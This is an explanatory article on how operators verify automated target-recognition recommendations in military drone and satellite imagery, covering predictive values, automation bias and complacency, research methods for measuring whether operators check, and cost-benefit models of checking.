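# How operators check automated target recommendations

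## What does checking a target recommendation involve?

An automated target-recognition aid is software that searches pictures or video from drones and satellites and marks objects that may be military targets. A person then accepts or rejects each mark. Armed forces collect far more imagery than their analysts can review, so they use these aids to help search it. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

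Each mark is in effect a recommendation to treat the object as a target. A recommendation that proposes an object or a person for attack is called a nomination. Some recommendations are wrong, and the operator can notice this only with information other than the mark. Checking means looking for that information before deciding, either by opening the raw imagery (the picture or video without the aid's marks) or by consulting another source.

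### One decision, step by step

Suppose a drone films a farm road. The aid runs the video through a recognition model and finds a shape that resembles a mobile missile launcher. A labeled box appears around the shape on the operator's screen. The operator can accept the label immediately, or can enlarge the frame, rewind the video to see where the vehicle came from, or check what another sensor recorded at the same spot before accepting or rejecting it.

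The first steps are similar in Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, with a yellow box around each one. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the models direct analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user selects a detected target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and orders the strike, all in one interface.

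CSIS adds that human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels and that the platform makes this quick. An analyst with that responsibility might open the raw video every time, or never. This is why people worry about rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without an examination that could have led to refusal.

Psychologists have studied the same choice with simpler alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, list three possible responses: comply with the alarm, ignore it, or cross-check it before deciding. They assumed that people first judge how far they can trust the alarms. Someone who is unsure has a reason to cross-check, but someone who thinks the alarms are nearly always right or nearly always wrong will probably decide without checking.

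### What a check costs

Checking a recommendation takes time away from other tasks. Schuler and Yang simulated this trade-off in a drone mission in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on one display, while an aid reported "danger" or "safe" about four photographs on another. They could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second out of a ten-second trial. Participants who opened the photographs to look for a human figure left the circle to drift and could lose tracking points. Tracking earned up to ten points a trial, while spotting a threat earned at most five, and fewer the longer it took.

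Checking a recommendation can take time away from other tasks. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, checking one container of product took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not work on a second, paid task. A later version required participants to inspect two measurements, which took about 14 seconds. Roughly six containers arrived each minute, so checking every one left little time for anything else. An operator who supervises several drones faces the same kind of trade-off, because the other drones go unwatched during a check.

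Software can reduce the effort of checking. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS recalled staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems, whereas Maven now puts the sources on a single map. That makes it easier to open a second source, but also easier to go from the yellow box to the strike order without opening one, so we can't predict from a shared interface alone whether operators will check more or less.

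### Why some checks are weak

In the chemical plant, anyone who opened the heat image of the container could know whether the alarm was right, because the image was always valid. Real imagery is rarely that reliable. The apparent launcher on the farm road may be a timber lorry, and at the available resolution the two may look alike to both a person and the software.

A second source may also not be independent of the first. NGA reports that Maven's detections feed into multiple other platforms. An operator who finds the same vehicle marked on two of them may be looking at one detection twice, and if the software misread the original image, both marks repeat the error. A radar return or an intercepted radio signal from the same place would be better evidence, because a shadow that causes a false detection in a camera image is unlikely to affect a radio receiver.

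The aid's explanations have a related weakness, in that they don't always help an operator check its answer. Some software highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced its output, but the highlighting doesn't establish whether those parts belong to a launcher. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the software gives. This is a theory to explain other researchers' inconclusive results, and the paper does not test it with a new experiment.

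### Hits, misses and false alarms

An aid can either raise an alert or stay silent, and each response can be right or wrong. The counts below are from the 100 trials that each participant completed in Schuler and Yang's study.

| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Aid reports danger | Hit: 21 | False alarm: 9 |
| Aid reports safe | Miss: 11 | Correct rejection: 59 |

Two rates describe the aid itself. Its hit rate is the share of real threats that it flags, here 21 of 32, or 66%. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9 of 68, or 13%. The false alarm rate is different from the chance that a given alert is false, which is 30% here because 9 of the aid's 30 alerts were wrong.

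Designers can trade misses against false alarms by changing the aid's alert threshold. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a cockpit display that warned of approaching aircraft. With a neutral threshold, the display detected 36 of 46 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it detected 42 and raised 16 false alarms. Designers typically prefer the lower threshold because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm, which leaves operators with more false alarms to sort out.

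### How often an alert is right

The operator on the farm road does not much need to know the hit rate. The useful number is the chance that this box, now on the screen, contains a launcher. That is the positive predictive value: the share of the aid's alerts that are correct. The negative predictive value is the share of its all-clear reports (or silences) that are correct. Both depend on the aid and also on the base rate, meaning how common targets are among the objects that it examines. Writing *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

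positive predictive value = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

negative predictive value = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*]

If 5% of objects are targets, a set of 1,000 objects contains 50 targets and 950 other objects. An aid that detects 90% of targets and falsely marks 10% of other objects would mark 45 of the targets and 95 of the others. Only 45 of its 140 alerts would be correct, so its positive predictive value would be about 32%.

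The same aid looks far better where targets are common:

| Objects that are targets | Hits per 1,000 objects | False alarms per 1,000 objects | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |

The software is the same in every row and classifies 90% of objects correctly. A buyer who tested it on pictures in which half the vehicles were launchers would find that nine in ten alerts were correct, but might then use it in a district where launchers are rarer and two in three alerts are wrong. The 90% figure is also a poor guide because, where 5% of objects are targets, an aid that never marked anything would classify 95% of them correctly.

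The effect is well known outside the military. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) that even a sensitive warning with few false alarms will mostly sound when no crash is coming, because crashes are rare. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the conflict alerts may be false. In an experiment, Manzey and colleagues kept an alarm system's hit rate at 80% and its false alarm rate at 40%, and varied only how often faults occurred. As faults became more common, the positive predictive value rose from 10% to 90%, while the negative predictive value fell from 98% to 41%.

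The same arithmetic shows how much a check depends on the second source being independent. Before any alert, the odds that an object in the 5% district is a target are 1 to 19. An alert from the aid multiplies those odds by nine (90% divided by 10%), to 9 to 19, which is the same 32% probability as before. Suppose a second source has the same two rates but makes its errors independently. If it also indicates a target, the odds rise to 81 to 19, a probability of 81%. If it merely repeats the first source's detection, the probability stays at 32%, even though both sources indicate a target.

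### Going along with the aid

Compliance means acting as an automated aid advises when it raises an alert. Reliance means taking no action when the aid stays silent or reports that all is clear. Schuler and Yang use the example of a smoke detector to separate blind from verified compliance. A person who leaves the building as soon as the alarm sounds is complying blindly, while someone who looks for smoke or fire before leaving is showing verified compliance. Both people leave, so researchers can tell them apart only by also recording whether they checked.

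Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that, in principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value. But false alarms can also reduce reliance. In their experiment, students searched blurred images for the digit 3 using red and green cues. In two of the groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were correct 95% of the time relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were correct only 75% of the time showed no reliance on them. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alarms on reliance in their first experiment, so it seems to depend on the task.

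A person who follows the aid when it is wrong makes one of two errors. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as accepting the timber lorry as a launcher. An omission error is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured both in a flight simulation with 80 students. Half of them had an aid that failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. All the gauges were accurate, and the students knew it. On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions and missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves missed an average of 0.18 of those same six events, which shows that most of the omissions came from having the aid.

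Skitka counts it as a commission error when a person follows an aid that other evidence contradicts, whether they never consulted that evidence or saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. The number of commission errors alone therefore cannot show whether people failed to look at the other evidence.

Researchers use two further terms for the tendencies behind these errors. Complacency is checking an aid less than a stated standard requires. Automation bias is giving the aid's advice more weight than the available evidence warrants, which includes not looking for that evidence. The definitions overlap. An operator who accepts the launcher label without opening the video, when the standard requires opening it, is complacent and may also show automation bias. An operator who opens the video, sees something that looks like timber and still accepts the label has met the standard and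 shows only automation bias. An operator who skips a required check on a correct label is complacent but has not made an error.

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and concluded that they describe different forms of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the point above that checking a recommendation takes time needed for other tasks. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors, and it depends on similar attentional processes. The review found both tendencies in experts as well as beginners.

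The stated standard in the definition of complacency matters because not every unopened image is a lapse. In the earlier example of a district where 5% of objects are targets, an operator who checked all 140 alerts without a mistake would remove the 95 false alarms but still miss five launchers, because the aid never marked them. Finding those five would mean searching the 860 unmarked objects, or 172 looks for each launcher found. Whether an operator who leaves those images unopened is complacent depends on how much time and effort a look takes and how much harm a missed launcher could do.

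## How do researchers find out whether an operator checked?

A log of decisions doesn't show whether an operator checked a recommendation before accepting it, so researchers also need a record of what the operator looked at before deciding. Many studies lack this record and report only how often people agreed with the aid.

### Why agreement is poor evidence about checking

A run of 20 acceptances is well short of proof that an operator never checks. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, with errors that fall at random. An operator who checks every recommendation and never makes a mistake has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of agreeing with the aid 20 times in a row. An operator who accepts everything without checking will always agree, so the run is only 2.8 times as likely from an operator who never checks as from one who always does. A supervisor who started with even odds between the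 two should end up about 74% confident that the operator never checks.

The problem gets worse as aids improve:

| Aid's accuracy | Chance that a perfect checker agrees 20 times in a row | Length of run at which that chance drops below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 82% | 299 |

Disagreeing with the aid doesn't prove that an operator checked, either. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect checker rejects those 50. An operator who rejects one recommendation in 20 at random also rejects about 50, but only two or three of those are wrong. Both operators agree with the aid about 95% of the time.

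Researchers can tell these two people apart by planting recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many each person approves. This measures how many errors the operator catches but, like Skitka's count of commission errors, it doesn't show whether the operator looked at the evidence.

Researchers who study AI advice in general often infer from a person's final decision whether they suspected an error or checked the advice, without observing either step. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people who use chatbots and similar systems for tasks. They distinguish suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it against another source, and letting it affect the decision. Nearly all the studies measured the effect on the decision, but only six of the 18 in their summary table examined checking.

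Researchers cannot always infer from agreement whether people checked. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded the two separately. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before responding. Some also saw how uncertain the model was, in one of three formats. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. A diagram with a separate uncertainty score for each step of the argument made them search and open links less, but did not make them agree more. The researchers would have missed that drop in checking if they had measured only agreement. Medical questions are very different from drone video, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but agreement and checking can change independently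 in any task where people may accept or reject advice without checking it.

### Deference in a simulated drone strike

The experiments closest in subject to machine-assisted killing have this limitation. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

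A robot then gave its opinion. Unknown to participants, it disagreed on half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. Participants could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed it in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. First answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%.

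These figures measure deference. They don't measure how often people check, because the participants had no way to check. The correct answer depended on a symbol that had been visible for about two-thirds of a second, and participants could not replay the sequence. The picture of the buildings stayed on the screen while they deliberated, but studying it would not have helped, since the task was to remember the symbol, not to work out who was inside.

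In that position, it can be sensible to switch to the robot's answer. Someone might have a memory that is right 72% of the time and mistakenly believe that the robot is right 80% of the time. If the two disagree, either the person is right and the robot wrong (0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144) or the reverse (0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224). Given those beliefs, the robot's answer has a 61% chance of being correct, so switching is the better choice. The online participants rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. In both experiments, the people who switched had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept it.

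The participants overrated the robot. It had told them that it could be wrong, but they got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance of discovering how inaccurate it was. Holbrook and colleagues write that they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. Their results are good evidence that people defer to an AI when they are unsure and can't look again. The experiment could also have measured checking if it had included a replay button and logged who pressed it.

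### Counting the readings that an operator opens

A more direct method is to hide the evidence until people ask for it, as in AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system runs itself until something breaks. An alarm then lights up and an aid proposes a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The screen hides the tank levels, gas flows and history graphs that could confirm or refute the diagnosis. Clicking one opens it for ten seconds, and the software logs the click. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears at irregular intervals, so they can't give the diagnosis their full attention.

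A log of clicks is of little use unless researchers have some idea what the operator should have opened. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, therefore began with a task analysis that listed the readings needed to test each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings, and moderately complex ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings plus two interventions in the system, because the readings alone left two diagnoses possible.

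They then calculated three measures for the period between the alarm and the participant's first repair order:

- **Relevant readings (AVIS-R):** the share of all the readings useful for testing the diagnosis that the participant opened.
- **Necessary readings (AVIS-N):** the share of the readings needed to settle the diagnosis that the participant opened, counting any required interventions. These readings are a subset of the relevant ones.
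- **Checking time (AVT):** the number of seconds from the alarm to the first repair order, whether or not that order was correct.

A study's conclusion can depend on whether it measures the share of relevant readings that participants open or the share of necessary ones. If five readings are relevant to a diagnosis and three of them are necessary to test it, a participant who opens the three necessary readings scores 60% on relevant readings and 100% on necessary ones. Another who opens two necessary readings and one of the other relevant ones also scores 60% on the first measure, but scores 67% on the second and has not fully tested the diagnosis. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the share of relevant readings opened fell during the session, while the share of necessary readings stayed at about 93.5%. Using the first measure alone, researchers might have concluded that participants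 were growing neglectful, when they had mostly stopped opening unnecessary readings.

AutoCAMS can also record checking while the aid is silent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey counted how many readings participants opened per minute during the two minutes before each fault. For the period after an alarm, they used a score from 0 (no check) to 1 (a complete check). The count before a fault has no value that represents a complete check, because the aid has not yet given a diagnosis and so there is no set of readings that would verify it. The count can show that one group looked more often than another, but not whether either group looked enough.

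To judge that, researchers need a standard for how often someone with several tasks should look. Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents one for a flight simulation. Their model defines the best way to divide attention among the tasks and assigns a penalty to the strategy a participant actually uses.

A click shows only that a reading was on the screen. Some AutoCAMS participants opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis. To find out why, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation in their second experiment as soon as the participant accepted or rejected the diagnosis. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. They then compared the answers with the log to distinguish participants who noticed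 that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed it anyway from those who opened the readings without taking them in.

The method would be harder to apply to imagery. An engineer can list the readings that distinguish a leaking valve from a blocked one, but probably nobody can list in advance the views that would show whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Hiding the evidence may also change the behavior that researchers want to measure, because people who would glance at a picture already in front of them may not click to reveal a hidden one.

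### Switching between displays

Schuler and Yang used a coarser version of the same idea in their drone task, where the software only had to record when participants switched from the tracking display to the photographs. From these records the researchers calculated how often people followed the aid without looking:

blind compliance = P(report and no cross-check | alert)

blind reliance = P(no report and no cross-check | silence)

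The first formula gives the share of alerts after which the participant reported a threat without opening the photographs. The second gives the share of silences after which the participant neither reported a threat nor opened the photographs.

An operator with a blind compliance of 40% may have checked fewer than the other 60% of alerts, because people can also ignore an alert without looking. Suppose two operators each receive 30 alerts and report a threat on 12 of them without opening the photographs. One opens the photographs for the remaining 18, and the other dismisses those 18 unseen. Both have a blind compliance of 40%, but the first checked 60% of the alerts and the second checked none.

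Schuler and Yang label blind compliance above 90% "extreme use" of the aid and below 10% "extreme disuse". But an operator who opened the photographs after every alert, and reported every threat they found there, would have a blind compliance of zero. That person would count as an extreme disuser despite using the alerts as a cautious designer might hope. A study therefore needs to report both blind compliance and the share of alerts that people checked.

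Recording switches doesn't require a list of necessary readings, but it provides less detail. All four photographs appear together, so researchers can't tell from the log whether a participant searched each of them or glanced at one. If a platform puts the imagery, the map and the aid's labels on one screen, there may be no switch to record.

### Following the eyes

Eye tracking can fill part of that gap. A camera films the operator's eyes, and software estimates many times a second where on the screen the operator is looking. The researcher draws a boundary around the raw imagery and records how often the gaze enters it (visits) and how long it stays (dwell time). Everything can remain in view, as it would at a real workstation, and looking takes no extra effort.

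How well eye tracking shows whether an operator checked depends on the screen layout. If the raw video has its own window, looking at that window before the decision is reasonable evidence that the operator consulted the video. If the aid draws a labeled box around the vehicle in the video itself, the tracker can't distinguish reading the label from examining the vehicle, because both are in the same spot. Small targets are also a problem, because an error of one degree in gaze direction moves the estimated gaze point by about a centimeter on a screen 60 centimeters away, which may be more than the width of the vehicle.

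Even a precise eye tracker records only where the eyes point, not what the person takes in. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode. People can also notice things at the edge of their vision, so not looking directly at information is strong evidence of not checking it only when the information is too fine to see from the side.

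Dwell time can add information that a count of visits lacks. In AutoCAMS, participants who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when its diagnoses were right, whereas those who followed the wrong diagnosis did not. But an operator may look at a vehicle for a long time because they are examining it carefully, struggling with a poor image, or thinking about something else. An experienced analyst may need only a moment to check it.

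Some researchers hope to use gaze as a running measure of trust, since a questionnaire interrupts the task. They expect people who trust an aid to look less at the raw data. That may hold on average, but people have other reasons to look or not to look. An operator who trusts the aid may open the video because the rules require it, and one who distrusts it may be too busy to look. In AutoCAMS, trust slowly recovered after an early error by the aid, while checking stayed at its raised level. Gaze therefore needs support from other evidence as a measure of trust, but a visit to the imagery is useful evidence that an operator checked, whatever the operator's trust may be.

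### Response times and people's own accounts

Response times are the easiest record to collect, because most systems already log when an alert appeared and when the operator answered it. Researchers can use them more reliably to rule out a check than to confirm one. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, a check took about eight seconds, so a participant who answered after two seconds cannot have completed one. A participant who answered after 12 seconds may have checked, but may also have hesitated or turned to the second task.

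The AutoCAMS measure of checking time has the same weakness, because it includes everything participants did between the alarm and the repair order. Participants whose aid would carry out the repair for them sent the order sooner than those whose aid offered only a diagnosis, but the groups did not differ significantly in the overall share of necessary readings they opened. A researcher who had only the times might have concluded that the faster group checked much less.

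Researchers can also ask operators whether they checked, but the answers depend on memory, which is imperfect even a moment after the decision. When Manzey and colleagues stopped their simulation, four of the 77 participants who had correctly rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened. People may also overstate their diligence, particularly if they were explicitly told to check, as the AutoCAMS participants were.

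Questions about confidence or satisfaction give even weaker evidence that an operator checked. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched with a language model reported a better experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Researchers learn more by asking what the evidence showed. An operator who can say that the vehicle had six wheels and a flat bed has probably looked at the image, and a researcher can check the answer against it.

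## How much checking is worth its cost?

A sensible way to decide how much an operator should check is to weigh the time and effort a check takes against the harm it can prevent.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the aid has marked a vehicle as a launcher. The operator can accept the mark unseen, reject it unseen, or check it and then decide. The best choice depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the alert is correct (its positive predictive value)
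- *F*, the cost of accepting a wrong alert
- *M*, the cost of rejecting a right one
- *c*, the cost of a check, which for now always reveals the truth

The three costs need a common unit, such as points in an experiment. Accepting unseen costs *F* whenever the alert is wrong, so on average it loses (1 − *p*)*F*. Rejecting unseen costs *M* whenever the alert is right, so on average it loses *pM*. Checking loses *c* every time, but the decision is then correct. Checking is therefore best when

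*c* < (1 − *p*)*F* and *c* < *pM*

Take *p* = 0.95, *F* = 100, *M* = 10 and *c* = 1. Accepting unseen loses 5 on average, rejecting unseen loses 9.5, and checking loses 1. The operator should check every alert, although 19 in 20 are correct. With the same costs, the best choice changes at very low and very high values of *p*:

| Chance that the alert is correct | Loss if accepted unseen | Loss if rejected unseen | Loss if checked | Best choice |
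|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject unseen |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 1 | Check |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | Check |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | Accept unseen |

Checking is worthwhile only when *p* is between *c*/*M*, which is 10% here, and 1 − *c*/*F*, which is 99%. If an aid is right 99.5% of the time, the operator's best choice at these costs is to accept its alerts without checking them.

The upper threshold rises sharply if a wrong acceptance is catastrophic. If *F* is 10,000, blind compliance is best only when *p* exceeds 0.9999. Even if an aid's alerts are right 99.9% of the time, accepting them unseen would lose 10 per alert on average, ten times the cost of a check. It would also be very hard to show that an aid had passed the threshold. To be 95% confident that fewer than one alert in 10,000 is wrong, a tester would need about 30,000 verified alerts in a row without an error,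 and the result would hold only where targets were about as common as in the test.

The same reasoning applies to objects that the aid leaves unmarked. In the earlier example, where 5% of the district's objects are launchers, the aid missed five launchers among 860 unmarked objects. A perfect look at one of those objects is worth its cost only if a missed launcher costs more than 172 times as much as a look. With *M* = 10 and *c* = 1, the ratio is only 10, so an operator who leaves all 860 unopened is not complacent. The operator should, however, check all 140 alerts in that district, because only 32% of them are correct.

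The drawbacks of checking grow with the operator's workload, and they include the chance that a real launcher drives away during the check. The best choice can therefore differ between two operators who have the same aid and see the same picture.

### Putting numbers on the costs

In a University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) gives the same rule in terms of rewards and penalties as the optimal strategy for operators who can verify alerts, and credits it to a working paper by Jessie Yang. *F* becomes the reward for correctly dismissing a false alarm plus the penalty for acting on one, because an operator who acts on a false alarm loses the reward and incurs the penalty. Likewise, *M* is the reward for reporting a real threat plus the penalty for missing one. If all four amounts are equal and a check costs half as much as one of them, the operator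 should dismiss alerts without checking when fewer than 25% are correct, accept them without checking when more than 75% are correct, and check in between.

Schuler says the best compliance rate in that middle range equals the positive predictive value. This is right if the operator checks every alert and reports the threats that turn out to be real. It would be a mistake to accept 60% of alerts without checking them because 60% are correct.

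Schuler then worked out the best strategy for an experiment in which 125 students did the same drone task as in Schuler and Yang's study. The students were in five groups, with aids whose alerts were correct between 18% and 67% of the time. A correct decision about a threat earned up to five points and a wrong one earned nothing, so *F* and *M* were both 5. To estimate *c*, Schuler compared tracking scores on trials with and without a check and found an average difference of 3.97 points.

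At that many points per check, checking could never improve a participant's average score. The best strategy was to accept every alert unchecked if more than half were correct and to dismiss every alert unchecked otherwise. With *F* and *M* both at 5, this strategy loses at most 2.5 points per alert on average, and only when alerts are right half the time. (In general, no check is worth more than *FM*/(*F* + *M*) points.) Participants still checked many alerts, but because the best number of checks was zero, nobody in the experiment could have checked too little by this standard.

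The 3.97 figure is rough. It comes from comparing trials on which people chose to check with trials on which they chose not to, so if poor trackers checked more often, their low scores would inflate the figure. But it also leaves out the detection points participants lost by reporting a real threat later. Unless the true loss from checking is below 2.5 points, checking would not be worthwhile at any level of accuracy.

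The rule also assumes that the operator knows *p*. Schuler's participants were not told *p*, but they learned after each trial whether they had been right. A drone operator may not find out until much later, or ever, and in that case checking is one of the few ways to learn how good the aid is. A check that isn't worthwhile for the current alert may still be worthwhile because what the operator learns about the aid helps with later alerts.

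### Missing errors without being complacent

When an operator monitors several displays, the optimal rate of looking at each one depends on how quickly it changes, how often it goes wrong, how much harm a missed failure would do and what else needs watching. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator is complacent only if they look less often than this, and Moray developed the argument in 2003. Experimenters had been inferring complacency from missed failures, but an operator who looks at the optimal rate will still miss some. If the best plan is to look at a display for a moment every 40 seconds, and a fault shows on it for only ten seconds, an operator who follows the plan will miss three faults in four.

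Part of their objection was that calling behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", as quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model of optimal sampling to data from an earlier flight simulation. In the model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently, which seems to support calling them complacent. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. Their inference seems reasonable if complacency means increasingly neglecting a system that has earned trust. It is weaker if complacency means sampling less well than the optimal strategy, because people can improve and still fall short of it.

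A good reply to Moray and Inagaki is that missed failures matter whether or not anyone was complacent. The aid whose alerts are right 99.5% of the time gives five wrong alerts in every 1,000, and an operator who follows the rule accepts all five. That loses 500, compared with 1,000 for checking everything, so the operator has done nothing wrong by this standard, but five wrong targets have still gone forward. If an organization finds this intolerable, either it counts a wrong acceptance as a loss of more than 100, in which case it should require checks, or it needs to make checks less burdensome.

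The optimal rate of checking also assumes a fixed workload for the operator. If a commander assigns one person eight drones instead of two, each check takes attention away from more drones, and the operator may then be right to skip checks that used to be worthwhile. Even if the calculation justifies skipping them, it doesn't address whether the commander should have assigned eight drones.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, associate negligence with following an automated cue without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, and hold that this may be a moral failure in high-stakes decisions. They do not count errors that stem from an unreasonable workload, or from having no time to verify, as automation bias. They agree with Moray and Inagaki that an overloaded operator should not take the blame, but disagree about an operator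 who had time to check and calculated that it wasn't worthwhile, largely over whether the operator may treat the decision as one of a thousand. If one of the five wrong alerts had clear contrary evidence a click away, Jovchevski and colleagues could call the failure to check negligent, while by Moray and Inagaki's test it would not even be complacent.

### Checks that can fail

The check so far has been perfect. Real ones are not, and as Manzey and colleagues found, some people open all the necessary evidence and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Let *d* be the share of wrong alerts that the operator notices on checking, and suppose that the operator accepts every alert in which they notice no error. Checking now loses

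*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*F*

on average, because some wrong alerts survive it. It beats accepting unseen when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*dF*. With the earlier costs and *d* = 0.6, checking an alert that has a 95% chance of being correct loses 3, against 5 for accepting it unseen. The point above which blind compliance is best falls from 99% to about 98.3%.

The lower threshold, below which the operator should reject alerts unseen, moves much further. With a perfect check, it was a 10% chance that the alert was correct. With a check that misses 40% of errors, it rises to 82%, because too many errors get through and a wrong acceptance counts as ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. In the district where 32% of alerts are correct, checking each alert and accepting any that show no error would lose about 28 per alert, while rejecting them all unseen would lose about 3. A weak check can make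 the aid's alerts useless there, even if the reviewer carries it out conscientiously. The operator would need better evidence, or a policy of accepting only alerts that the evidence positively supports.

Checking can also lead an operator to reject correct alerts. If it does so for a share *e* of them, the added loss is *peM*. If *e* is 5% and the other numbers stay the same, checking does more harm than good once more than about 99.2% of alerts are correct, even if it takes no time or effort. Above that level, the loss from rejecting correct alerts exceeds the benefit of catching the few wrong ones.

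### What a review adds

These quantities also give the number of errors that a review removes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the operator opens the imagery for half of all recommendations, and on opening it notices 60% of the errors. The expected number caught is

50 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15

and the other 35 pass. Of those, 25 pass because the operator never opened the imagery and ten because the operator opened it and saw nothing wrong. If the operator rejects no correct recommendations, the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong falls from 5% to about 3.6%.

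Opening all the imagery would raise the number of errors caught to 30, while noticing every error in the half that the operator opens would raise it only to 25. Instructing operators to open all the imagery would therefore help more here than training them to read it perfectly, although it would also double the number of checks.

Operators can wrongly reject many recommendations, because most of those they open are correct. If an operator rejects 5% of the 475 correct recommendations they open, they lose about 24, more than the 15 errors they catch. At the costs used above, the review is still worthwhile, because it prevents losses of 1,500 and costs 500 for the checks plus about 240 for the wrongful rejections. If a missed target cost as much as a wrong strike, the same review would do more harm than good.

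The calculation assumes that the operator is as likely to open a wrong recommendation as a right one. An operator who is good at spotting doubtful marks might open 80% of the wrong ones and catch 24. But if the aid's errors are mostly objects that closely resemble launchers, the operator has no visible reason to check them, and one who opened only 30% of the wrong ones would catch nine. All three operators could have opened 500 recommendations each, so the number opened doesn't determine how many errors are caught.

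The 60% chance of noticing an error should also be used with care, because the frame that misled the software may mislead the operator too. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are easy to spot, with a 90% chance of being noticed, and the other 20 are hard, with a 15% chance. The average is 60%. If a new version of the aid makes none of the easy errors, the same operator's chance of noticing an error falls to 15%, and someone who opens half the recommendations will catch one or two of the 20 remaining errors. Tests with planted errors can likewise overstate the chance of noticing an error if the planted errors are easier to spot than the aid's own.

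Reviewers can help most when they have information that the software lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, start from the point that full automation may not be optimal if people have such contextual information. For the vehicle on the farm road, this could be a report that a timber company works nearby, which would help reviewers catch an error that a second look at the blurred shape would probably not reveal.

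### How much of the decision is the operator's?

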